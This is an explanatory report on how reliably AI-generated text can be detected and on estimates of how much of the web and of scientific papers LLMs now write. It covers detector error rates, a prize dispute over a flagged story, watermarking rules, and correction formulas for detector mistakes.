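With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which would be close to useless in practice. No detector limited to a false-positive rate of 1% could catch more than 21% of AI texts. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of more than about 0.55.

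Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but consider the conclusion too pessimistic, because a detector can combine evidence from several samples. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an LLM's passages and 40% of people's, and the passages are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.2. A detector that flags every passage containing the phrase will wrongly flag 40% of the passages written by people.

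In a batch of 100 independent passages, about 60 will contain the phrase if the LLM wrote them all, and about 40 if people wrote them all. Calling the batch AI-written if the count exceeds 50 gives the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. The TV between the two kinds of batch rises to roughly 0.96. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, as long as the two sources differ at all, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows.

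Detectors do better on longer passages partly because each sentence can serve as a sample. *SnapJudge* found that Pangram 4's detection rate on mathematical papers depends heavily on length. But a text has a limited number of sentences, and because they share a subject and an author, each adds less evidence than an independent sample would.

A collection of texts has no such limit. If 4,400 out of 10,000 passages contain the invented phrase, and the rates of 60% for LLMs and 40% for humans are right, an LLM wrote about 2,000 of them. This count doesn't identify which ones, so the reply is far more useful to someone estimating the AI share of a whole literature than to someone judging one author. The reply assumes that the two rates are known, and researchers have to correct the estimated share for errors in them.

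### From the failures of 2023 to the tests of 2026

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to 2023. That January, OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, and none reached an accuracy of 80%. Liang and colleagues tested detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to Hans and colleagues, commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of these essays. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases, which makes their text more predictable.

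These results describe products that developers have since replaced, and the finding about non-native writers has not held for the better new detectors. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. In independent tests, commercial products also now fail far less often than they did in 2023.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from four LLMs. The three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of human passages in every genre, and Pangram fewer than 1%. None of the three missed more than 7% of the AI passages in any genre. The fourth detector, a free, open classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, wrongly flagged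 between 31% and 78% of human passages, too many for a study to rely on it.

These are best-case figures because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best on the test passages themselves for each detector and genre. For Pangram, it ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Someone checking an unfamiliar text can't tune the cut-off this way.

The research organisation Epoch AI avoided the problem by using each product's verdict at its default setting. In mid-2026 it tested the products on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all published before ChatGPT's release, and on passages from three recent LLMs. Some of the AI passages were responses to a plain request, and others imitated a particular author's style.

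| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, plain request | AI passages missed, imitating an author | Imitations missed, scientific writing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Detectors now recognise ordinary LLM prose almost every time, but they are worse at catching LLM text that imitates human writing. In scientific writing, each detector tested missed about a quarter or more of these imitations. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that rewriting AI text can also lower the chance of detection. Both weaknesses lead to underestimates of the AI-generated share.

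The results also bear on the theoretical dispute, because a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Catching 75% of imitated scientific passages with no false positives therefore implies a TV of roughly 0.75 or more. LLM writing was still far from the point where detection becomes impossible, even when the LLM was imitating another writer.

Test passages are cleaner than what people publish. The open Pangram model's false-positive rate rose from 1% on a test collection to as much as 28.5% on old web pages. Its sensitivity for English was about 72% without a set of texts resembling the model's training data, but Visokay and colleagues got 90% with those texts included, so it is important to know what a detector was trained on before trusting its score. Most of the other test texts came from LLMs of around 2023, so the figures may not apply to current LLMs.

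The commercial Pangram 4 did far better than the open model. In the same sample of old web pages, Pangram 4 flagged two and the open model flagged 1,593, with no overlap. Pangram 4 also detected 71% of AI text in languages other than English, about twice the open model's rate. A claim that "Pangram" found something is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing which Pangram model was used.

Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero gave the same label to about 490 of the "human" articles, but it labelled 108 of the "AI-generated" ones human. Nobody knows who wrote those 108, so the comparison can't establish which detector was wrong. But it suggests that real articles are harder to classify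 than near-perfect scores on test passages imply.

Pangram Labs, GPTZero and Originality.ai all sell their detectors, so they have an interest in publishing good results. Three of the four people who wrote the EditLens paper work at Pangram Labs. The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000, and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. The two flags in 20,100 old web pages are compatible with the first figure. *SnapJudge*, which reports weaknesses in Pangram, proposes a rival detector. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial interest. Apart from any commercial interest, many studies of AI shares use some version of Pangram, so an unnoticed flaw in it would affect many of their estimates at once. Agreement among those estimates would therefore not show that they are accurate.

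In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) objects to how Pangram advertises its detector. A detector can be accurate overall and still useless. If 20 of 1,000 texts are AI-generated, a program that labels every text human is 98% accurate but detects none of them. Bender notes that one Pangram case study reports only missed AI texts (two of 1,000 labeled human) and another reports only false positives (none in 25,996 student essays). A detector could easily keep either kind of error low by allowing more of the other. She is also suspicious of perfect scores, because they often mean that test material has leaked into the training data.

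Her general point is sound, and the blog posts deserve the criticism. But the criticism doesn't refute the evidence for Pangram, because the technical report gives both error rates, and Epoch AI measured both at the same default setting.

### What a flag proves about one author

In October 2026, the Caine Prize put "The Blue Fighter" under review. The story, by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza, is about a father who ruins his family by buying exotic fish. The detector was Pangram, and the journalist was Vauhini Vara, writing in *The Atlantic*. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that Kundizeza said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse, and that he objected to the idea that a change of style should cast doubt on a writer.

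The chance that a flagged story is AI-generated depends on what share of stories of this kind are AI-generated and how often the detector wrongly flags human-written ones. Nobody has measured either number. The table shows that chance under different assumptions, for a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and with no other evidence about the story.

| False-positive rate for such stories | If 1 in 10 such stories is AI-generated | If 1 in 100 is |
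|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The first row uses roughly Pangram 4's false-positive rate on old web pages. The last uses Originality.ai's rate on fiction in Epoch AI's test, where it wrongly flagged 16 of 165 human passages. Pangram flagged none of those 165, so the last row probably far overstates its error rate. But the first row's rate comes from web pages, not short stories, and neither test was designed to measure errors on literary fiction by Zimbabwean writers.

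*The Atlantic* told NPR, for *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners 100% human. That counts against the idea that Pangram routinely flags prize-winning African fiction, but 25 results are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the rate were 11%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives among 25 stories.

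The prize's trustees looked for other kinds of evidence. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, they interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had an independent forensic investigator examine the data attached to his drafts. The investigator found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and publisher also supplied records of how the story developed between April and June 2025. On 11 November the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood.

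Drafts and timestamps are evidence of how someone worked, which a detector can't supply. They aren't infallible either, but together with the interviews they address the actual accusation. If the trustees are right, the flag was a false positive, which even a very good detector will produce when people run it on enough stories. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 100 false accusations across a million human manuscripts.

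The number of false accusations a group faces also depends on how often its work is checked. NPR reports that all the writers accused in the year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. Even a detector with the same error rates for everyone would produce more false accusations against one group if editors and journalists checked that group's work more often. Testing the software can't rule this out, because the unfairness would come from how people use it.

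A flag can also be technically correct but misleading. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* points out that Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A flag therefore proves little about a story that its author wrote in Shona and had an LLM translate. A high score can justify asking the author for drafts, but a penalty requires more evidence.

### Watermarks and marking duties

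Developers could make detection easier by marking text as an LLM generates it. In one well-known design, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the system uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a "green" list of tokens from the vocabulary, then makes those tokens slightly more likely to appear. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

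If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 150 is about seven standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. The watermark deliberately makes AI writing differ more from human writing, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that their bound can then be close to 1. The method also largely avoids bias, because the choice of green tokens doesn't depend on the author's style or native language.

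A watermark covers only text from systems whose developers add one. As Hans and colleagues point out, watermarking requires full control over the generating model, and anyone can run an openly published model without a watermark. Short texts contain too few tokens for a reliable count, and rewriting can remove the watermark. A researcher estimating the AI share of the web would also need a way to check for every developer's watermark.

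Some governments now require marking. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The requirement took effect in August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

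The European rules leave large gaps for anyone who wants to count AI text. They exempt systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, which covers much AI-assisted writing. A separate rule requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could print AI-generated articles without telling its readers if an editor had checked them. Metadata also doesn't carry over when someone copies the words into a new document.

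Marks can therefore establish a minimum for how much text came from an LLM, but a missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. A missing mark would not have cleared Kundizeza, who had to show his drafts.

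## How much of the web is AI-generated?

The best current estimate is that AI wrote or edited text on about a quarter of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026, and on about a third of the English pages. Among newly published English articles, the share is close to half. But Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages collected a month earlier from the same archive. All these figures come from detectors that make mistakes, though simple algebra can correct for much of the effect.

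### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The pages a detector flags are a mixture of AI-written pages it has caught and human-written pages it has flagged wrongly:

Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The flagged share would equal the false-positive rate if people had written every page, and the sensitivity if AI had. The formula calculates where the observed share falls between these two values. Epidemiologists use the same correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

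The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and caught 72.5% of AI texts in tests. If a detector with those rates flags 27% of a set of English pages, the true AI-written share is (0.27 − 0.045) ÷ (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.225 ÷ 0.68, or about 33%. Out of 1,000 pages, it would catch 240 of the 331 written by AI and wrongly flag 30 of the 669 written by humans, for a total of 270 flags.

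If the detector flags only 5% of the pages, the same calculation gives 0.005 ÷ 0.68, or 0.7%. About nine in ten of those flags are mistakes, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the exact false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | True share if 27% of pages are flagged | True share if 5% of pages are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 34.1% | 2.2% |
| 4.5% | 33.1% | 0.7% |
| 5.5% | 32.1% | Below zero |
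| 10% | 27.2% | Below zero |

A one-point error in the false-positive rate hardly changes the estimate when the detector flags 27% of pages. When it flags 5%, the same error can triple the estimate or make it negative. A negative estimate means that the assumed false-positive rate was too high for those pages. Errors in sensitivity matter more when the share is large. If the detector actually catches 90% of AI texts, a flagged share of 27% implies a true share of 26% instead of 33%.

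Estimates are more sensitive to error when the detector misses more AI text. The open Pangram model caught only 36.3% of AI texts in languages other than English. With the same false-positive rate of 4.5%, that detection rate would more than halve the denominator, so an error in the flagged share would shift the estimate more than twice as far.

### A model of the archive

Error rates vary too much across the web for one pair to represent all of it. Among English pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model wrongly flagged 5.2% on .com sites and 2.2% on .edu sites as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues therefore built a model that applies the formula's logic separately to many groups of pages.

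The study used all 71 Common Crawl snapshots published from January 2019 to August 2026. It drew up to 20,000 domains from each snapshot, taking extra from the small set of well-connected sites, and then sampled pages within each domain. This produced 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, grouped by language, length, domain ending and position in the web's network of links.

The model allows each group's AI share to change smoothly over time. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 serve as a control. LLMs had written almost nothing online by then, so the model treats most flags on those pages as mistakes and uses them to estimate the false-positive rates. It estimates sensitivity mainly from test collections of known AI text. LLMs and web pages have both changed since 2021, so the model also allows each error rate to shift once after the control period.

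The open Pangram model scored every page, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, scored the pages containing English. Their mistakes on human text were unrelated. They both flagged the same 5,278 of the 1.77 million control pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. A page flagged by both detectors is therefore much more likely to contain AI text than a page flagged by only one.

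The Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to combinations that would produce the observed flags. Visokay and colleagues then averaged across the groups, weighting each by its number of pages in the archive. Their estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

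That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Suppose the share of pages a detector flags in one group rises from 5% to 15%. AI may have written more of the pages, or the detector may have begun to misjudge newer human pages, and the flags alone don't show which. To separate the two, the model assumes that error rates changed only once. Other versions of the model with that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, and the data couldn't show which version was right.

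The second detector, Binoculars, caught between 34% and 73% of AI texts in the test collections, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that the open Pangram model flagged. Either many of Pangram's flags are wrong or Binoculars misses text from current LLMs. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) provides good evidence that Binoculars misses such text. Its program for finding websites written mostly by LLMs, which is built on Binoculars, recognised none of the test sites generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The web-wide estimate for recent pages therefore rests largely on the open Pangram model.

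The estimate could also be too low. The fitted model puts the open Pangram model's sensitivity on English pages at 97% or more in the control period and roughly 93% after the shift. Both figures are far above the 72.5% it achieved across the test collections. If its sensitivity on today's web pages were 72.5%, the formula would give an AI share above 40% for English-only pages from the same flags, instead of 33%.

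The model's estimate is also slightly too high at the start, at about 2% for December 2021, whereas the commercial detector Pangram 4 found almost no AI text on pages from that period. About a quarter is still a sensible central estimate, but the decimal places mean little.

### Differences by language and domain

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026, 20.2% of pages that mix English with another language, and 17.0% of pages with no English. The gap between English-only pages and those with no English grew from 0.6 percentage points in February 2023 to 15.8 points in August 2026.

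The direction of that gap is more certain than its size. More than half of the sampled pages without English are in languages that none of the test collections cover. Across versions of the model that allow the error rates to shift, the estimate for these pages ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, while the English-only figure barely changes. An average for all other languages is also a poor guide to any one of them.

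Commercial sites have far more AI text than universities and governments do. The Pew count gives much lower figures but a similar ranking.

| Domain ending | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Language explains little of the gap between domain endings. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted their estimates to give every domain ending the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, the AI-generated share fell to 26.4% for .com and rose to 7.5% for .gov. The low figures are less reliable, as in the 5% example. In the Pew sample, the 0.8% for .gov represents five of 669 pages, and the detector had already flagged between 0.2% and 0.4% of .gov pages in 2021, when there was little AI text.

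### Counts of new pages

Studies of new pages find higher shares. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35% of English pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their figures of 10% and 35% would be consistent if about a quarter of all English pages in the archive were that recent. But pages that carry a date may be more likely than others to contain AI text.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of new English-language sites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text rose from essentially zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025. The study sampled sites from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the researchers took monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 and scored them with version 3 of the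 commercial Pangram detector.

Bestvater and colleagues cite this match as support for their own figure, but it is weaker support than it looks because the studies cover different periods. One sample contains sites that were new in mid-2025, while the other combines pages from late 2022 through July 2026. Both studies also use detectors from the same company.

The highest of these shares comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) by the marketing agency Graphite, which ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Graphite counted an article as primarily AI-generated if the detector attributed most of the text to AI, with or without human involvement, or, for GPTZero, if it classified the article as AI or mixed. Averaged across the three detectors, the AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, 49.6%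 in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

Detector errors are unlikely to explain a figure that high. On 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, the three detectors had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. They missed an average of about 1% of articles that the researchers generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for these average error rates lowers the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. However, the researchers didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which detectors may miss more often.

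The choice of pages probably matters more. Graphite included only pages with a publication date and code identifying them as articles. Publishers add such code partly to help search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that compete for search traffic. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl. If people write most of those sites' articles, the archive overstates AI's share of everything published. The same objection applies to the other counts based on Common Crawl.

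He and Govindan used a stricter standard, counting a site only if its prose came mostly from LLMs. They required at least 15 pages of English prose per site and combined the scores for those pages, which reduced the rate of wrongly flagged sites to 0.12%. Mostly LLM-written sites made up 2.0% of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 and 20.9% of sites first archived between January and July 2026. This is a lower bound, since their detection program misses sites made with many recent LLMs.

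A closely edited site can have a much lower share. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) examined 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of them as AI-generated at a false-positive rate of 1%, and subtracting the expected false positives left 4.36%. This is a lower bound because it leaves out AI-generated articles that the detector missed. In the same study, GPTZero flagged as many as 20% of United Nations press releases from 2024, but fewer than 1% of comments in a small set of political forums on Reddit.

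| Study | Works counted | Date | Treatment of detector errors | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages with at least 500 characters of main text, all languages | August 2026 | Corrected for false positives and misses | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | Corrected for false positives and misses | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived English pages of any length | July 2026 | Uncorrected | 10% |
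| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Uncorrected | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites | Mid-2025 | Uncorrected | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, counted if primarily AI-generated | First quarter of 2026 | Uncorrected, but measured error rates are low | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New sites with at least 15 pages of English prose, counted if mostly AI-generated | January to July 2026 | Lower bound | 21% |
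| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles | August 2024 | False positives subtracted; lower bound | 4% |

Most of these figures can be true together. A third of existing English pages and half of new English articles could both be AI-generated, because existing pages include so many old ones. Mostly AI-generated sites should also be rarer than sites with some AI text. The gap between 10% and 33% still needs explaining, because both figures describe English pages from the same archive, a month apart.

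### Why two counts of English pages differ threefold

Both teams used the open Pangram model, so the difference in their results must come from the text they gave it and how they treated its scores. The month between the snapshots accounts for less than one percentage point.

The largest cause seems to be pages with little text. Visokay and colleagues set a 500-character minimum, which excluded 42% of page captures. If the same proportion of English pages was excluded and none of those pages contained detectable AI text, their 33% would become 19% of all English pages. They calculate that their detector would flag between 13% and 19% of English pages without the length limit and the text cleaning.

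They write that this range brackets the 10% from Pew, but 10% lies below it. The calculation therefore explains somewhere between 14 and 20 of the 23 percentage points that separate the two estimates. The rest could come from several other differences:

- Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the text in the body of the page, while Visokay's team first extracted the main text. Menus, notices and footers can obscure the style of an article. When He and Govindan removed short pages, pages without proper prose and pages full of repeated text, the proportion of AI sites they missed fell from 13.7% to 1.5%.
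- The Pew team chose a cut-off that made the open model's results resemble those of the commercial Pangram 3.3. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of old English-only pages in the other study. A setting that flags so few human pages will usually miss more AI pages too.
- The 10% is a plain count of flags. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the formula would raise it to 12.6%, so this matters only if the detector missed far more on uncleaned pages than in tests.
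- The 33% covers pages in English only. If the Pew sample also includes pages that mix English with another language, the comparable estimate from Visokay's team is about 28%.

Nobody has run both procedures on the same pages, so the size of each effect is unknown. The figure of a third is more relevant for pages with a reasonable amount of text. The 10% figure covers all English addresses in the archive, including those that lead to a login form or a list of links, and it is probably somewhat low even for that broader group.

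### A flat share of new articles and faster growth overall

Graphite reports that AI's share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025, while Visokay's team reports that its share of all pages has since grown almost twice as fast as before. AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new pages is flat, because new pages replace old ones, but a flat share on its own should make that growth slow down.

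A hypothetical archive starts with only human-written pages. Each year it replaces a randomly chosen fifth of its pages, and AI writes half of the replacements.

| End of year | AI share of existing pages | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 18.0% | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 24.4% | 6.4 points |
| 4 | 29.5% | 5.1 points |

The increases shrink because a growing share of the pages being replaced are already AI-written. For growth to speed up, the archive would have to replace pages faster. The estimates for English-only pages imply that the AI-written share rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 33% in August 2026. If AI wrote half of the incoming pages, the archive would have had to replace about 40% of its English-only pages a year to produce that rise.

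Part of the answer may be that Graphite counts only articles. The AI-generated share could have levelled off among blog posts and news while growing among shop listings, company sites and other pages. He and Govindan found many service businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, among the mostly AI-generated sites.

Site owners may also be rewriting old pages, which can keep their original publication dates and so never appear as new. He and Govindan studied 34,172 sites with pages last modified both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked distinctly more like LLM writing. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed the same pattern. The later pages include new pages as well as rewritten ones, so the result can't establish how much rewriting contributes.

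Measurement errors could create a false plateau or a false acceleration. The program built on Binoculars showed AI's share of new sites peaking at 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and then dipping, but He and Govindan suspect that it missed text from newer LLMs. That explanation fits Graphite's plateau less well, since its three detectors caught nearly all the unedited text from the newer LLMs it tried. The acceleration could be false if the open Pangram model has wrongly flagged more human pages over time. The late rise disappeared in the pilot that allowed for gradual drift.

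The uncorrected Pew figures also accelerate. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 3.8% of English .com pages in the first half of 2024, 5.5% a year later and 9.4% a year after that. They used a different cut-off, so the acceleration is less likely to be a product of the Bayesian model. But both studies used the same underlying detector, so a drift in its errors could affect both.

Their counts of words and punctuation don't depend on a detector, but the evidence is ambiguous. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, a set of words that LLMs favour appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in the first half of 2024 and 26.0 times in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Only the word counts fit a plateau in the AI-generated share. Because LLMs' word choice and punctuation change between versions, neither measure can settle whether the share has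 levelled off.

The AI-generated share of new articles can therefore stay flat while the growth of AI text across the web accelerates, but only if that text is also coming from other sources. The most likely ones are other kinds of pages and rewritten pages.

### The forecast of 90% by 2026

A much larger number circulated long before these measurements. It comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes (fabricated or altered recordings and images of people) by Europol, the European Union's police agency. eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology* dates the report to 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

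Europol's report cited unnamed experts who thought that up to 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". It defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated using artificial intelligence", which would include an AI-retouched photograph, and said that most of it was made for games or to improve services. The forecast was therefore not an estimate of what share of web pages AI would write.

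The 90% figure lost its qualifications as it spread. The headline of Maggie Harrison's Futurism article *Experts* said that 90% of online content "will be" AI-generated. After a reader questioned his use of the figure, Matt Klein traced it in 2024 for his newsletter ZINE and found that he had taken it from Futurism, which had taken it from Europol. By October 2025, Axios was describing it as Europol's own estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated.

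The forecast was wrong about text. AI wrote or edited text on about a quarter of archived pages in August 2026, and even among new articles the share is about half. The figure closest to the forecast comes from the marketing software company Ahrefs, cited by He and Govindan, which reported in 2025 that 74% of new pages included AI content. That figure covers only new pages, so it is weak evidence about online content as a whole. None of these studies measured images, video or audio, so they can't test the original forecast, which covered more than text.

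### What would settle the differences

The disagreement over English pages would be the easiest to resolve. Someone could take 10,000 pages from one snapshot, apply both teams' procedures, and then change the length limit, the text cleaning and the cut-off one at a time. This would measure how much each possible cause contributes to the disagreement.

Running better detectors on a random sample of recent pages would help check the web-wide estimate. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 to check old pages but not those from 2026, where the uncertainty is greatest. A commercial Pangram test by He and Govindan included 1,320 pages and cost about $100, so testing several thousand pages might cost hundreds of dollars. If Pangram 4 and an unrelated product such as GPTZero both found much less AI text than the open model did, the gradual-drift version would look more plausible. If they found a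 similar amount, that would support the main estimate.

Researchers also need pages of known origin to check the detectors. They could ask the owners of randomly chosen sites how they produced particular pages and request any drafts. Some owners would refuse or mislead them, but even a few hundred well-documented pages would give error rates for the real web. For other languages, researchers also need test texts from current LLMs, which the existing multilingual collection lacks.

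Researchers could find out why the AI-generated share of all pages is accelerating by following a fixed sample of addresses from one snapshot to the next and recording which pages are new, which have disappeared and which have new text. Common Crawl already holds many of the copies they would need.

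## How many scientific papers are written with AI?

By the end of 2025, LLMs had probably suggested or changed some of the wording in most new biomedical papers, but they had written very few from beginning to end. Papers are easier to sample than web pages because databases record when each one appeared and where its authors work, but estimates for 2025 still range from 12% to 77%. Most come from word counts, which researchers convert into shares in two ways. Mixture models compare new papers with text the researchers generated with an LLM, while excess-vocabulary methods compare them with older papers.

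### Mixture models

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a mixture model to study 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024, drawn from the preprint sites arXiv and bioRxiv and 15 journals in the Nature group. Liang's team had earlier used the same kind of model on peer reviews.

The model treats a collection as a blend of human and AI sentences and looks for the blend that best explains its words. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 2% of sentences by people and 10% of sentences by an LLM. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in new papers, the AI share α has to satisfy this equation:

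4% = (1 − α) × 2% + α × 10%

The answer is 25%. The calculation is the same one used to correct a detector's errors, except that the detector is a single word. The word appears in 2% of papers written without AI (its false-positive rate) and 10% of papers written with AI (its sensitivity).

One word makes a poor detector, so Liang and colleagues use the whole vocabulary:

1. They count how many sentences in papers from 2020 contain each word.
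2. They have an LLM condense paragraphs from human-written papers into outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. An LLM that sees only a title tends to invent results, whereas this procedure keeps the content roughly the same.
3. They count the words in the LLM's sentences in the same way.
4. For each sentence in a new paper, they calculate how probable its words are under the human frequencies (P) and under the LLM's (Q).
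5. They choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the value that maximises Σ ln[(1 − α) × P + α × Q].

A sentence that fits the LLM's frequencies much better than the human ones raises α, but the model doesn't need to classify individual sentences as human-written or AI-written.

To test the model, Liang and colleagues mixed AI text into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in known proportions of up to 25%. The estimates were all within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. The test papers were at least a year newer than those used to train the model, so it remains accurate despite a year or so of ordinary change in scientific writing. But the researchers produced the AI text themselves, and scientists may use LLMs differently.

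The estimated AI share depends heavily on how often LLM text is assumed to use a given word. If the LLM text that scientists publish contains "pivotal" in 6% of sentences instead of 10%, the same 4% in new papers implies an AI share of 50% instead of 25%. Real estimates have differed by about as much. For computer-science abstracts posted on arXiv in early 2024, Liang's team estimated 18%, while Geng and Trotta, who also used a mixture model, estimated 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues see this difference as a sign that such results depend strongly on the chosen prompts and LLMs.

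By September 2024, Liang's estimates ranged from 4% to 22%:

| Papers | Abstracts | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 15 Nature journals | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 7.7% | 4.1% |

These estimates are shares of sentences, not of papers, and they count only sentences that an LLM changed substantially. When the researchers had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts from each field, the estimates rose by only about one percentage point. The estimate for a field could therefore be close to zero even if every author in it used an LLM to fix grammar.

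The low figures are also the least reliable. In November 2022, when there was almost no LLM text, the model estimated the share in mathematics abstracts at 2.5%, so about a third of the later 7.7% estimate may be error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones.

Within computer science, the estimated share was somewhat higher for authors who posted many preprints, for shorter papers, and for abstracts that closely resembled another abstract (23.0%, against 18.7% for the rest). LLMs may be making papers more alike, or researchers in crowded fields may be in more of a hurry. Liang and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation when they compared papers with high and low estimated LLM use. The two groups were about equally similar to their closest matches from 2022, but differed more in their similarity to other papers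 from 2023.

### Excess vocabulary

Kobak and colleagues estimated LLM use from changes in word frequency, so they didn't have to guess at scientists' prompts. The method comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency expected from its trend over 2021 and 2022. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If LLMs caused all of that excess, they processed at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

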